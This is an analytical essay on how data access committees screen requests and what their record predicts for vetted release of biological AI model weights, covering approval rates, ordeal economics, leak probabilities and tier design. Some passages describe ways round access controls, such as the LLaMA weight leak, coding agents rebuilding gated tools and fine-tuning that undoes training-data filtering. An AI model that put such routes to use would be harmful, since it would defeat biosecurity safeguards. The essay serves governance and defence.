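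The small percentages can also make weak screening look harmless. Four bad-faith users are a tiny share of 949 approved people, but any one of them could copy a whole dataset.

### Four explanations for a high rate

A committee may approve nearly everyone because it does not really review requests, or because the process deters misusers from applying. Reviewers may send weak requests back until they are good enough to approve. Or few people may ever have wanted to misuse the data. Several of these explanations can be true at once, but they predict different things.

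| Explanation | Withdrawals | Resubmissions | Incidents | Data that would test it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No real review | Few, and unrelated to reviewers' questions | Few, mostly to fix clerical errors | As common as if anyone eligible could have the data | Decisions on test requests with a planted problem |
| Deterrence | Few after submission, but many people start a form and never file it | No clear prediction | Rare among approved users, though misusers may turn to other sources | Requests before and after a change in the terms |
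| Correction | Many, often after a question from reviewers | Many, with changes to the research itself | Fewer honest mistakes, but little change in deliberate misuse | Every version of each request, with reviewers' comments |
| Few bad actors | Few, for ordinary reasons such as lost funding | Few, for ordinary reasons | Rare even when the data holder looks hard, and even where review is light | Random audits of users |

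A low incident count may mean that bad actors are deterred from applying, or that there are few of them to begin with. A committee that approves everyone without real review would also see few incidents if nearly all applicants were honest.

### What the published records suggest

Correction has the most support. According to *Did Not Meet Requirements*, a list published by ClinicalStudyDataRequest.com, the site that shares drug companies' trial data, reviewers usually ask for more information before turning a proposal down. Ten proposals on the list failed because they did not ask for anonymised patient-level data, which is what the site exists to share. At this first stage, requesters abandoned about five proposals for every one the site turned down. A requester who drops out after a reviewer's question may be busy or may have no good answer.

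A small New Zealand repository of genetic data on species that matter to Māori shows the same ambiguity. Volunteer groups of guardians, called kaitiaki, decide on access. *Aotearoa genomic data repository* reports 15 requests in about 18 months, with eight approved, four rejected and three still under consideration. All four rejected applicants had given too little information about how they would use the data, even after prompting. Asking for detail may screen out some people with a false purpose without requiring reviewers to judge motives, but a capable liar can supply the detail.

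Dementias Platform UK comes closest to publishing the figures needed. Its study committees declined 80 of the 377 requests they considered, and Bauermeister and colleagues report that 49 of the 80 asked for data that did not exist or were not relevant to the analysis. Any refusals over doubts about an applicant are among the other 31, so they made up at most about 8% of the requests considered. Applicants withdrew another 19 requests before approval, and 19 more ended after approval. The reasons for those withdrawals would help show whether reviewers' questions drove anyone away.

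NIH could test the correction explanation with records it already keeps. According to NIH's guide to dbGaP, the system gives separate statuses to requests that the signing official sends back, that the committee wants revised and that the committee rejects. If NIH published how many requests passed through each status, and how many were never resubmitted, readers could see how much correction contributes to the 78% approval rate.

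Some of the committee members surveyed by Lawson and colleagues do check who the researcher is, so "no real review" is too strong as a general description. A data holder could find out whether those checks would catch someone by filing test requests, for instance with an invented affiliation, much as companies send their own staff fake phishing emails. If a committee approved 16 of 20 such requests, b for that kind of deception would plausibly lie between 58% and 92%. Despite the wide range, this result would rule out good screening, which thousands of ordinary approvals could not do.

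Recorded incidents are rare, as the explanation based on few bad actors predicts, but the rate differs between sources. *A Mechanism for Controlled Access to GWAS Data* reports eight incidents among nine approved users, against 749 approved projects, a rate of about 1%. NIH's later figures give a rate of 0.04% of approved requests. Part of the gap arises because the first rate is based on projects and the second on requests. The committee in the first case was also responsible for only six studies, so it may have noticed more incidents.

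### When a cost sorts applicants well

Delays and paperwork might still protect participants if they discouraged people who would misuse the data. Economists call a burden an "ordeal" if people must bear it to qualify for something and it benefits nobody directly. Eyal and Herlitz give long waits, travel and form-filling as examples in health care.

The idea comes from *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients* (1982), in which Nichols and Zeckhauser asked how a government could direct aid to those who need it most when it cannot observe need. Suppose a payment would benefit one person by 100 units and another by only 10, and the burden of applying is equivalent to losing 11 units. The first person applies because they would still gain 89 units, while the second doesn't because they would lose 1. People with less need therefore screen themselves out, and no official has to assess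 either applicant.

An ordeal can even leave the intended recipient better off. In a second example, one worker can earn twice as much per hour as another. The government wants to pay the low earner but sees only income, so the high earner could work less and collect the payment too. The government can prevent this by limiting the payment to 1.25 units. It can instead require recipients to earn less than the low earner would choose to. This rule hurts the low earner a little but hurts a high earner posing as poor much more, so the government can raise the payment to 1.575 units without attracting the high earner, and the low earner gains overall. The equivalent for research data would be a condition that deters misusers so strongly that the data holder could safely release more detailed records to everyone else.

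All this depends on the burden of applying falling much more heavily on impostors than on the people the programme is meant to serve. Nichols and Zeckhauser thought that tedious administrative procedures might have this effect in welfare programmes. Two later studies tested whether the burden of applying does fall this way.

### Applying for aid in Indonesia

*Self-Targeting* (Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment with an Indonesian cash programme that paid very poor households about $130 a year for six years. The researchers randomly divided 400 villages into two equal groups. In one group, officials listed households that might qualify, visited them and enrolled those that passed a test based on about 30 questions, such as what the roof was made of and whether the family owned a motorbike. In the other group, households had to travel to a registration site and wait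 in line to take the same test, and they lost roughly half a day's work by applying.

Beneficiaries in the villages that required an application were considerably poorer, consuming 21% less per person than those enrolled automatically. Among the poorest 5% of households, the share receiving the money rose from 7% under automatic enrolment to 16% when households had to apply. Among the richer half, it fell from 2.5% to 1%. The small effort of applying improved the selection at both ends, although about 40% of the very poorest households did not apply.

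Making the application harder did not further improve the selection of applicants. Alatas and colleagues also randomly varied how far people had to travel to apply. Moving the site from about 0.3 to 1.9 kilometres away reduced the number of applicants, but discouraged rich and poor in roughly equal proportions.

The asset test explains most of the difference. Alatas and colleagues modeled households' decisions and estimated that about 80% of the selection came from richer households expecting to fail the test, and only about 20% from differences in the burden of applying. Because applicants faced a real test, having to give up half a day was enough to deter people who expected to fail but not those with a good chance of passing.

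Their model suggests that longer waits could have sorted people more only if the average wait exceeded 17 hours. People also find ways around ordeals. When queues grew long in a pilot, villagers handed out numbers so that they could wait at home. In some villages, both spouses had to attend unless a local leader certified in a letter that one was away, and 28% of the households interviewed there brought such a letter.

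### When US disability offices closed

Deshpande and Li (2019), in *Who Is Screened Out?*, found the opposite effect in a study of 118 closures of US Social Security field offices. These offices help people apply for disability benefits, but staff elsewhere decide whether an applicant is disabled enough to qualify, so a closure made applying harder without changing who judged the medical case. Deshpande and Li compared areas that lost their nearest office with areas that would lose theirs several years later, before and after each closure.

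Applications fell by 10%, but the number of people who received benefits fell by 16%. Deshpande and Li judge the selection by whether approvals per application rise when the cost of applying rises. Here they fell:

(1 − 0.16) / (1 − 0.10) ≈ 0.93

After the closures, an application was about 7% less likely to succeed. Each zip code lost 3.3 applications and 2.6 approvals a quarter. The percentages imply that only about half of applications had succeeded before the closures, so the people who gave up seem to have had stronger cases than the average applicant. Some of the lost approvals may instead have come from people who still applied but documented their cases badly because they had less help.

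The largest declines were among people with moderately severe conditions, little education and low earnings. Crowding at the remaining offices accounted for 54% of the lost applications, longer distances for only 4%, and other burdens of switching offices for the rest.

Requests for research data resemble the US case more than the Indonesian one. Data requests and the US case both involve complicated forms that an experienced office can make much easier. A researcher at a large university has such an office, while a newcomer at a small college may not, regardless of what either plans to do with the data. The Indonesian households mainly gave up time, and the richer ones could see that they would probably fail.

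### What a higher cost does to applicants for data

Paperwork and delays can help a welfare programme by discouraging people who would gain little, because they usually need the money least. With research data, such people might include a student with a half-formed idea or a small team that wants one more dataset for comparison. Earlier evidence from economics and from laboratory mice suggests that easier access mostly brings in people like these, who had not used the resource before. Someone who plans to sell half a million people's records may value access far more than the student or the team does.

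A person will apply if the expected gain exceeds the cost:

π(v − dF) > c

Here π is the chance of approval, v is what the data are worth to the applicant, and c is the burden of applying. For someone who plans to misuse the data, d is the chance of getting caught afterwards and F is the penalty. For an honest and careful researcher, dF is close to zero.

Suppose access is worth $5,000 to a researcher and $20,000 to a misuser, and each has a 90% chance of approval unless the table shows otherwise.

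| Process | Researcher's expected gain | Misuser's expected gain | Who applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applying costs $2,000 | $2,500 | $16,000 | Both |
| Applying costs $6,000 | −$1,500 | $12,000 | Only the misuser |
| Applying costs $2,000, and review approves only 5% of misusers | $2,500 | −$1,000 | Only the researcher |
| Applying costs $2,000, and a misuser has a 5% chance of a $1 million loss | $2,500 | −$29,000 | Only the researcher |

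With these invented figures, tripling the burden of applying makes the pool of applicants worse, because the researcher gives up while the misuser still applies. If the misuser cared less about the data than the researcher did, the misuser would drop out first. Friction probably does stop some idle misuse, such as looking up a neighbour out of curiosity, but it is much less likely to stop someone with a strong financial or ideological motive.

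Effective review combined with a modest application burden keeps misusers from applying, as the asset test did with richer households in Indonesia. The committee then has no misusers to refuse, so its approval rate rises towards g. A committee rightly known for catching misusers could therefore have the same approval rate as one that never checks applications.

Review deters only people who expect it to catch them. The group that obtained the child brain data changed the topic named in its request because it expected a review, but it still applied.

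Data holders could adapt Deshpande and Li's comparison to a change such as NIH's 2025 security standard, but approvals per request would be the wrong outcome to measure. Suppose a new cost reduces requests from 1,000 to 900 and approvals from 780 to 740. The approval rate rises from 78% to 82%, which would count as better selection under their test. But if all five bad-faith applicants still apply, their share of requests rises from 0.50% to 0.56%. Deshpande and Li acknowledge that their test assumes officials and society agree on who deserves benefits. Data access committees mostly judge whether a project fits the participants' consent, which reveals little about whether the applicant is dangerous. Breaches per approved user, found by random audit before and after the change, would be a better measure.

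### Deterrence by traceability

Defenders of controlled access can reply that the process attaches a name and a signature to every copy of the data. Under NIH's Data Use Certification, the applicant's institution certifies that the research statement is truthful, and NIH publishes the applicant's name and project. Users must cooperate with any investigation. Repeated violations can also lead to measures against the institution, so colleagues and administrators have a reason to pay attention to what a user does.

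These conditions come much closer than paperwork to what Nichols and Zeckhauser require. An honest researcher can sign a true statement in a few minutes, while a dishonest researcher who signs a false one has something to lose, as in the last row of the table. Traceability also helps after a mistake. After one dataset was wrongly shared, NIH could tell all 64 users who had downloaded it to destroy their copies (NIH, 2018). If the files had been posted openly, NIH would have had no list of names.

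The deterrent is weak if misuse is hard to detect. At a 1% chance of getting caught, the expected penalty in the example falls from $50,000 to $10,000, and applying becomes worthwhile for the misuser again. NIH has learned of most known breaches from users' own reports and from whistleblowers, so a careful misuser might reasonably think the chance of getting caught is low. Data holders can raise that chance by marking each copy. UK Biobank, for example, gives each project its own participant codes.

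Someone who used a colleague's account or a false affiliation is also difficult to penalize. The case of Bryan Pesta suggests that even a professor with a job and a reputation to lose may not be deterred. One case does not show how many others decided against applying, which nobody has measured.

Traceability also creates some problems for honest applicants. A careful researcher may worry about the penalty for an accidental leak, and a signing official may refuse to certify a computer system that is probably good enough. But traceability does not require a wait of several months. If the signature and the published name provide most of the deterrence, a data holder could verify an applicant's identity, collect the signature and publish the project within days. A longer process would then be justified only by what reviewers find out in the extra time.

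## What this record predicts for access to model weights

A developer that managed access to its weights the way dbGaP manages access to data would probably approve most complete requests, lose small and foreign groups before they applied, and learn of a leak only after the file was public. These predictions rest mainly on the record for research data. Developers have granted access to weights on application since 2022, but they have disclosed more about the number of requests than about the number of approvals.

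### How developers have granted weights so far

In May 2022 Meta released OPT-175B, a language model about the size of OpenAI's GPT-3. Anyone could download the smaller models in the series. Researchers who wanted the largest had to apply, show an affiliation with a university, government body, civil society group or industry laboratory, and accept a non-commercial licence.

Meta used a similar process for LLaMA in February 2023 and decided each application separately. About a week later, someone posted a link to the weights on 4chan, an anonymous message board, and copies spread. By July, Meta had counted more than 100,000 requests for the model, though it did not say in its announcement how many it granted. Many of the requests probably came after the leak, from researchers who wanted a copy they were allowed to use. If so, Meta was still vetting people willing to follow the rules after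 anyone else could get the weights without its approval.

Meta released Llama 2 that month, allowed most commercial use and kept only a licence form. Meta's *Community-driven AI innovation comes alive with Llama 2* (2023) reports more than 150,000 download requests in the first week. At five minutes each, reviewing them by hand would have taken 12,500 hours, a week's work for more than 300 people.

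AlphaFold 3, a Google DeepMind model that predicts the structure of proteins and the molecules that bind to them, is closer to the current proposals. At first, researchers could use it only on the company's server. The Decoder reports that the later release of the code and weights addressed criticism of that limit. Applicants for the weights give their name, country and work email address, and their organisation's name, country and website, on a Google DeepMind form titled *AlphaFold 3*. According to Boston University, the only question on a second page is whether they will give colleagues access. The form has no field for a research plan, so a reviewer can check who is applying but not how they plan to use the weights.

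Google DeepMind's terms bar commercial use, sharing the weights outside the recipient's organisation, and using the model's output to train a similar model. These conditions mostly protect the company's business, as many of the refusals on the drug companies' platforms did. The company grants access at its sole discretion and aims to respond within two to three business days. Boston University tells its researchers to expect a reply in a few hours to a few days, far less than the two to six months that dbGaP applicants usually report.

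Universities interpret the same *AlphaFold 3* terms differently. The University of Hong Kong has every user file a separate request. Monash University tells users in its guide to get their own weights, and suggests legal advice if a project may have commercial interests. According to the University of York's *AlphaFold 3* page, users who complete a form accepting the terms should get access on the university's computing cluster within 24 hours. Access under the same licence can therefore take days longer at one university than at another.

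Many other developers share models through the website Hugging Face. According to its *Hub documentation*, a model's owner can require users to request access, and the site grants every request automatically unless the owner chooses manual approval. Automatic approval collects names without screening anyone. Under manual approval, Hugging Face says a rejected user cannot ask again, whereas NIH lets rejected applicants correct their requests. Owners can also withdraw access later, but this doesn't affect copies users have already downloaded.

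Waiting times for model weights vary. Intel's *How to Enable Hugging Face* tells users to expect approval for Llama 2 within one working day. In the forum thread *Gated Repo Permission Still Pending*, a user reports that requests for later Llama models had stayed pending without explanation, and another user points to copies that anyone can download. In *Unable to access Llama 3.3 despite attaining it through Llama.com*, the applicant had approval through Meta's own site but not through Hugging Face. People with smooth approvals rarely post about them, so these threads can't be used to estimate how often such problems occur.

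Refusals are just as hard to count. In *Request for reconsideration of gated model access*, hallowheart asked Meta to reconsider its refusal to grant access to an image model and gave an affiliation with Harbin Institute of Technology in China. The US government has restricted exports to that university since 2020, which may explain the refusal, but the post includes no reason. Neither Meta's announcements nor Google DeepMind's form includes the number of approvals or refusals. Hugging Face lets owners of gated models download a report of who has access, so they could publish such figures.

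### Vetted access in 2025 and 2026

Proposals to control access to biological models date back to at least 2023, when *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* listed access management among 25 possible measures. The paper argued that restricting computing power would not work well because these models are small, and that users could get around safeguards once a developer released the weights.

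The more recent proposals treat weights and hosted access separately. Carter and Butchello would ask less of someone who uses a model on the developer's server than of someone who downloads it, at each of their three higher risk levels. For a tool at the third level, a hosted user would need only a confirmed identity and affiliation. Someone who wanted the weights would also need a reason to use the tool, and the developer might check a government ID, hold a video call or look up the applicant's publications. At the two highest levels, the licence would forbid passing the weights on.

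Companies that make synthetic DNA often require more than even the strictest of these checks before filling an order that resembles a dangerous sequence. For example, they may require a signature from the customer's biosafety officer. Carter and Butchello also acknowledge that the decisions will depend on the good-faith judgement of whoever makes them. CEPI, an international coalition that funds vaccine development, plans a similar arrangement for its platform of data and biological tools, with access tiered by the risk of misuse.

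Most of the vetted programmes that AI companies have opened offer hosted access. One example is OpenAI's programme for GPT-Rosalind, a model for life sciences research. At launch, only US-based organisations could apply, according to AI Directory. According to OpenAI's *Request access*, a form from the preview period, the release was limited and a member of staff would review each submission. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Rosalind-5.5* (2026) records that the company opened the programme to eligible organisations worldwide in September 2026. A separate plan for academic laboratories covers only US universities, according to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*.

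OpenAI also gives selected institutions a less restricted version of its services. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* concedes that the company's standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers". Here vetting reduces friction for the people it admits, because without it they would have only the restricted version. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes a test set that also allows verified researchers more access than the public. Models should refuse 249 of its 542 prompts from everyone, and another 149 from the public but not from verified researchers.

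Hosted access leaves the developer in control of the model. In 2026 Anthropic restored access to two of its Claude models after temporary restrictions under US export controls, according to HLTH (2026). Nobody could have imposed such a pause on people who already held the weights. This also means that a researcher who depends on a server can suddenly lose access for reasons unrelated to her conduct. If companies published the approval records of these hosted programmes, they would be better evidence about a data platform like UK Biobank's than about a tier that releases weights.

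### Five predictions

The record for research data supports five predictions about a tier that releases weights after a committee or the developer's staff reviews each request. They depend on the tier using checks much like those at dbGaP or in Carter and Butchello's proposal.

| Prediction | Confidence | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers approve at least three-quarters of complete requests | High | A tier with a fixed quota of copies |
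| Most refusals concern the form or the applicant's eligibility | High | A list of refusals in which dangerous projects outnumber mistakes |
| Signatures, contracts and security work take longer than review | Moderate | A tier that deals with individuals directly, or a long queue for reviewers |
| Small and foreign groups drop out first | Fairly high | Similar application rates at rich and poor institutions |
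| Developers learn of misuse late, if at all | High for downloads | Marked copies or audits that expose leaks before outsiders do |

Committees with very different rules have approved most of the requests they decided, from 78% at NIH in 2023 to 93% for one of the cancer trials. The exceptions had limited capacity or were asked for data they could not supply. A developer can copy weights at almost no cost, so it has less reason to ration them. Developers do ration hosted access. OpenAI's *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* (2026) reports more than 13,000 applications, for up to 65,000 places, when the first round had 10,000. The company held a lottery among eligible applicants because it had only about 15% of the places requested, not because of any danger.

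The second prediction is that ineligibility should account for a larger share of refusals for model weights than for research data. The reasons NIH and Vivli give for refusals rarely concern the applicant's motives, and model weights have no consent terms for a request to conflict with. A clerical mistake matters less if applicants can try again. If reviewers approve 78% of submissions and everyone refused resubmits once, 95% eventually succeed. Under a rule like Hugging Face's, which doesn't let refused applicants reapply, the 22% refused the first time stay out.

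The evidence for the third prediction is strong for data, but AlphaFold 3 shows that a developer can avoid most of the delay. Google DeepMind deals directly with the researcher and doesn't require a signing official, so she doesn't have to wait for her university unless it adds its own rules. A developer that required an institutional signature and a certified computer system, as NIH does, would cause the same delays.

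A tier would lose small groups mainly through eligibility rules and fixed costs, such as the cost of a secure computer system. Carter and Butchello warn that tests of legitimacy often favour established, well-funded institutions over newer ones, particularly in the Global South. The existing programmes fit this pattern. OpenAI started with US organisations, and Anthropic accepts applications for its team plan for scientists only from principal investigators or the equivalent, who can then add the people in their laboratories. NIH has a similar rule. This prediction is a little less certain because nobody has counted the researchers who wanted data but did not apply.

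The last prediction, and the most worrying for safety, is that private misuse of downloaded weights could go unnoticed indefinitely. NIH and UK Biobank depended heavily on users and outsiders to report breaches, but they at least received annual reports or ran a platform with logs. A developer might learn of a public leak within days, as Meta did, but it receives no record of what someone does with the weights on a private computer.

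### Where the analogy breaks

Data access committees can check a request against the terms participants consented to, and the comparison is simple enough for software to make. Model weights usually come with no such terms, so reviewers would have to decide for themselves whether, for example, a plan to redesign a virus used in gene therapy is acceptable. Two honest reviewers could easily disagree. Reviewers of weights might become stricter and less predictable than data committees. But few data committee members have review in their job description, and if the same is true for weights, reviewers would more likely check the applicant's affiliation and approve anything that sounded like research.

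Models trained on controlled human data are an exception, because NIH treats them as derivatives of the data and the original restrictions still apply. One of Carter and Butchello's interviewees went further, describing biological AI tools as a condensed form of their training data. Under that view, a committee would have something to check if the data came from patients, but not if the data came from public protein databases.

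A leak also does more damage to a weight tier. If someone leaks one heart study, dbGaP's other datasets remain under control, and whoever finds the file still has to work out who the participants are. If someone leaks a model, every copy works as well as the original and the tier has nothing left to protect. The risk grows with the number of recipients. If each of n recipients leaks with an independent probability q, then

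P(at least one leak) = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

NIH's record gives a rough starting value for q. By July 2018, NIH had recorded five approved users who shared, sent or posted data improperly, about 0.012% of approved requests. At that rate, a model with 1,000 recipients would have an 11% chance of leaking. If NIH noticed only one such breach in ten, the chance would be 69%. The rate may be too high for model weights, because most of those five users did not make the data public. But far more people want a powerful model than want research participants' genotypes, and LLaMA's weights leaked after about a week, so the rate may instead be too low.

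The third difference is that a researcher can often use another model instead. Nobody else has the records of a particular heart study, but most developers of biological models release their weights openly, according to AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), a report by the UK's AI Security Institute. The Joint Research Centre's *Biological AI models* (2026) draws on a dataset of 480 such models. The value of access is therefore only what the gated model adds to the best open one:

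apply if π(v − w) > c

Here π is the chance of approval, v is the value of the gated model, w is the value of the best open model, and c is the burden of applying. The researcher in the earlier example valued access at $5,000, and applying cost her $2,000, with a 90% chance of approval. If an open model gives her $3,000 of that value, applying would leave her $200 worse off on average, so she uses the open model. A misuser who values the gated model at $20,000 and the open one at $12,000 would expect to gain $5,200 from applying, if the chance of approval and the cost of applying were the same and no penalty followed.

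AI agents offer another way around access controls, by rebuilding the restricted model. *ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tested whether coding agents could rebuild published biological tools without internet access, given training data, a limited description of the tool, and a fixed amount of time and computing power. The agents came close to matching the released version of ProteinMPNN, which finds amino acid sequences to fit a given protein structure. They matched or exceeded the published results on one measure for a closed-source tool that designs molecules. No attempt clearly succeeded on RFdiffusion3, a more complex tool that generates structures atom by atom.

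Some agents may have remembered the open tools from their training, so the results could overstate what they can do with an unfamiliar tool. Still, the experiment suggests that withholding weights gives little protection to a simple tool whose training data are public. Giving agents the full paper instead of the abstract helped modestly on ProteinMPNN and not consistently on the others, so a vaguer paper may not protect a tool much either. *ReproBAIT* suggests that controlling training data deserves more study. If that is right, committees like NIH's may be a better template for guarding the data behind a dangerous tool than for guarding its weights.

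### The case for a tier

A weight tier could be worthwhile even if its operator rarely refuses anyone. Recipients must identify themselves and sign a licence, which may deter people with a career to lose. Each AlphaFold 3 file also contains an identifier unique to the request. If a file appeared online, Google DeepMind could trace it to one applicant, unless whoever posted it had removed the identifier. UK Biobank's project codes served a similar purpose, but they identified the project and not always the person responsible.

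A tier also limits the number of copies. By the formula above, cutting recipients from 1,000 to 100 reduces the chance of a leak from 11% to about 1%, or from 69% to 11% if NIH missed nine breaches in ten. This reduction doesn't depend on whether reviewers can tell good applicants from bad ones. A developer could get the same reduction from a lottery, though it would turn away researchers whose work might be very important.

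Withholding a model for some months can also give others time to prepare, for example by improving the screening of DNA orders. The time gained depends on the model. Coding agents could probably rebuild a simple tool soon after its publication, but the failures on RFdiffusion3 suggest that a complex tool could take longer to rebuild. Safeguards built into the weights are not a full substitute for withholding them. AISI found that removing dangerous material from a protein model's training data was effective, but that users might reverse this with further training.

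Finally, a tier should be compared with what the developer would otherwise do. It takes access away from honest researchers if the developer would have released the weights openly, but gives them something new if the developer would have kept the weights to itself. For academic users of AlphaFold 3, gated access to the weights was less restrictive than what came before. The model was available only on a server until Google DeepMind offered the weights on request, and Google DeepMind says the server still supports fewer ligands, the molecules that bind to a protein.

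### A projection for one tier

In this hypothetical example, a biological model falls in Carter and Butchello's highest risk level, and its developer releases the weights only for approved projects. No published record gives the demand for such a model or the review time per request, so most of the inputs are guesses.

| Assumption | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Requests in the first year | 2,000 | Guess; NIH estimates 4,430 a year for all of dbGaP |
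| Requests in the first month | 1,000 | Guess; demand for new models peaks early |
| Approval rate at each review | 78% | NIH in fiscal year 2023 |
| Resubmission | Everyone refused tries once more | Simplification |
| Ordinary review | 2 hours, then 1 hour for a resubmission | Guess |
| Closer inquiry | 8 more hours for 10% of requests | Guess |
| One reviewer's working time | 1,500 hours a year | Guess |
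| Applicant's preparation | 2 weeks | Same as the geneticist's request |
| Institution's signature | 4 weeks | Same as the geneticist's request |
| Contract | 4 weeks | Guess |

Reviewers would handle 2,000 first submissions, 440 resubmissions and 200 closer inquiries:

2,000 × 2 + 440 × 1 + 200 × 8 = 6,040 hours

That is slightly more than four full-time reviewers can do, so the developer needs five. At the hourly wage NIH uses for signing officials, the reviews would cost about $361,000. If the tier also required a certified computer system and 50 institutions had to build one at $100,000 each, they would spend $5 million in total, about 14 times the cost of the reviews.

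The result depends heavily on demand, so the next table adds a low and a high guess. The high guess uses the 13,000 applications that OpenAI received in two weeks for free ChatGPT access. A specialised model would probably attract fewer.

| Requests in the year | Reviewer hours | Full-time reviewers | Requests approved | Chance of a leak at NIH's recorded rate | Chance if NIH missed nine in ten |
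|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1,510 | 1 | 476 | 5% | 43% |
| 2,000 | 6,040 | 4 | 1,903 | 20% | 90% |
| 13,000 | 39,260 | 26 | 12,371 | 77% | Almost certain |

The leak figures treat each approved request as one recipient. They would be higher if every recipient shared the weights with a laboratory.

In a quiet month with five reviewers, a review might take one week. The application would then take 11 weeks in total, ten of them for the applicant's preparation, her institution's signature and the contract. Without the signature and the contract, it would take three weeks.

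The first month would be much worse. Reviewing its 1,000 requests would take 3,020 hours, but five reviewers can work only 625 hours a month. The last person to apply that month would wait almost four months for a decision, and about six months in total. Reviewers would not clear the backlog until the eighth month. For requests that arrived in the second or third month, review would still take longer than everything else combined, contrary to the third prediction. To keep up in the first month, the developer would need 25 reviewers.

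Shorter checks would help more than a moderate increase in staff. If an ordinary review took 15 minutes, enough to confirm an applicant's identity and affiliation, and one request in ten still got eight extra hours, total review time would fall to 2,210 hours a year. The last applicant in the first month would wait about three weeks for a decision. Shorter checks could weaken screening, depending on how well reviewers chose which requests to examine closely.

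Waiting also shortens the period in which access is worth having. If open models would catch up with the gated model in a year, an applicant who waits 11 weeks loses about a fifth of that period, and one who waits six months loses half.

### Design choices and their costs

The record most clearly supports keeping dangerous models on a server and releasing weights only for projects that cannot work there. A developer can monitor a server and cut off one user without relying on that person to delete anything. Carter and Butchello argue that hosting also helps researchers who lack the computers or expertise to run a model themselves. But the developer has to pay for computing and staff, and users have to trust it with their queries. One of Carter and Butchello's interviewees said that some scientists may not want to identify themselves at all, because they fear their research interests could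 make them targets for funding cuts or intimidation.

Some projects need to alter the weights or inspect them directly. For these, the developer could provide a secure computing environment that blocks downloads, an option Carter and Butchello also raise. Such an environment would have prevented a leak like LLaMA's if it also checked outgoing files. UK Biobank had to close its platform for months to add such checks, so a developer should have them working before it admits anyone.

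When a developer releases weights, a quick identity check with the applicant's institution would probably achieve more than a long form. Developers could also share a list of applicants under investigation, so that one developer does not approve someone another has just suspended. Such a list could harm innocent people, so it would need a time limit and a way to appeal.

Developers should let applicants correct mistakes and should have a person review unusual cases, such as a researcher at a new institute without a website. Both would take more reviewer time, and allowing corrections would also give dishonest applicants a second attempt. A shared secure facility would help small institutions, but a funder would have to pay for it. It might also have to be run independently of any single government. Carter and Butchello's interviewees doubted that some international users could take part in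 a platform run by a US agency.

Gated access also needs an end date or a regular review. Once an open model can do the same things, gating burdens honest researchers and protects almost nothing. But a developer that misjudges what open models can do and releases the weights cannot undo the release.
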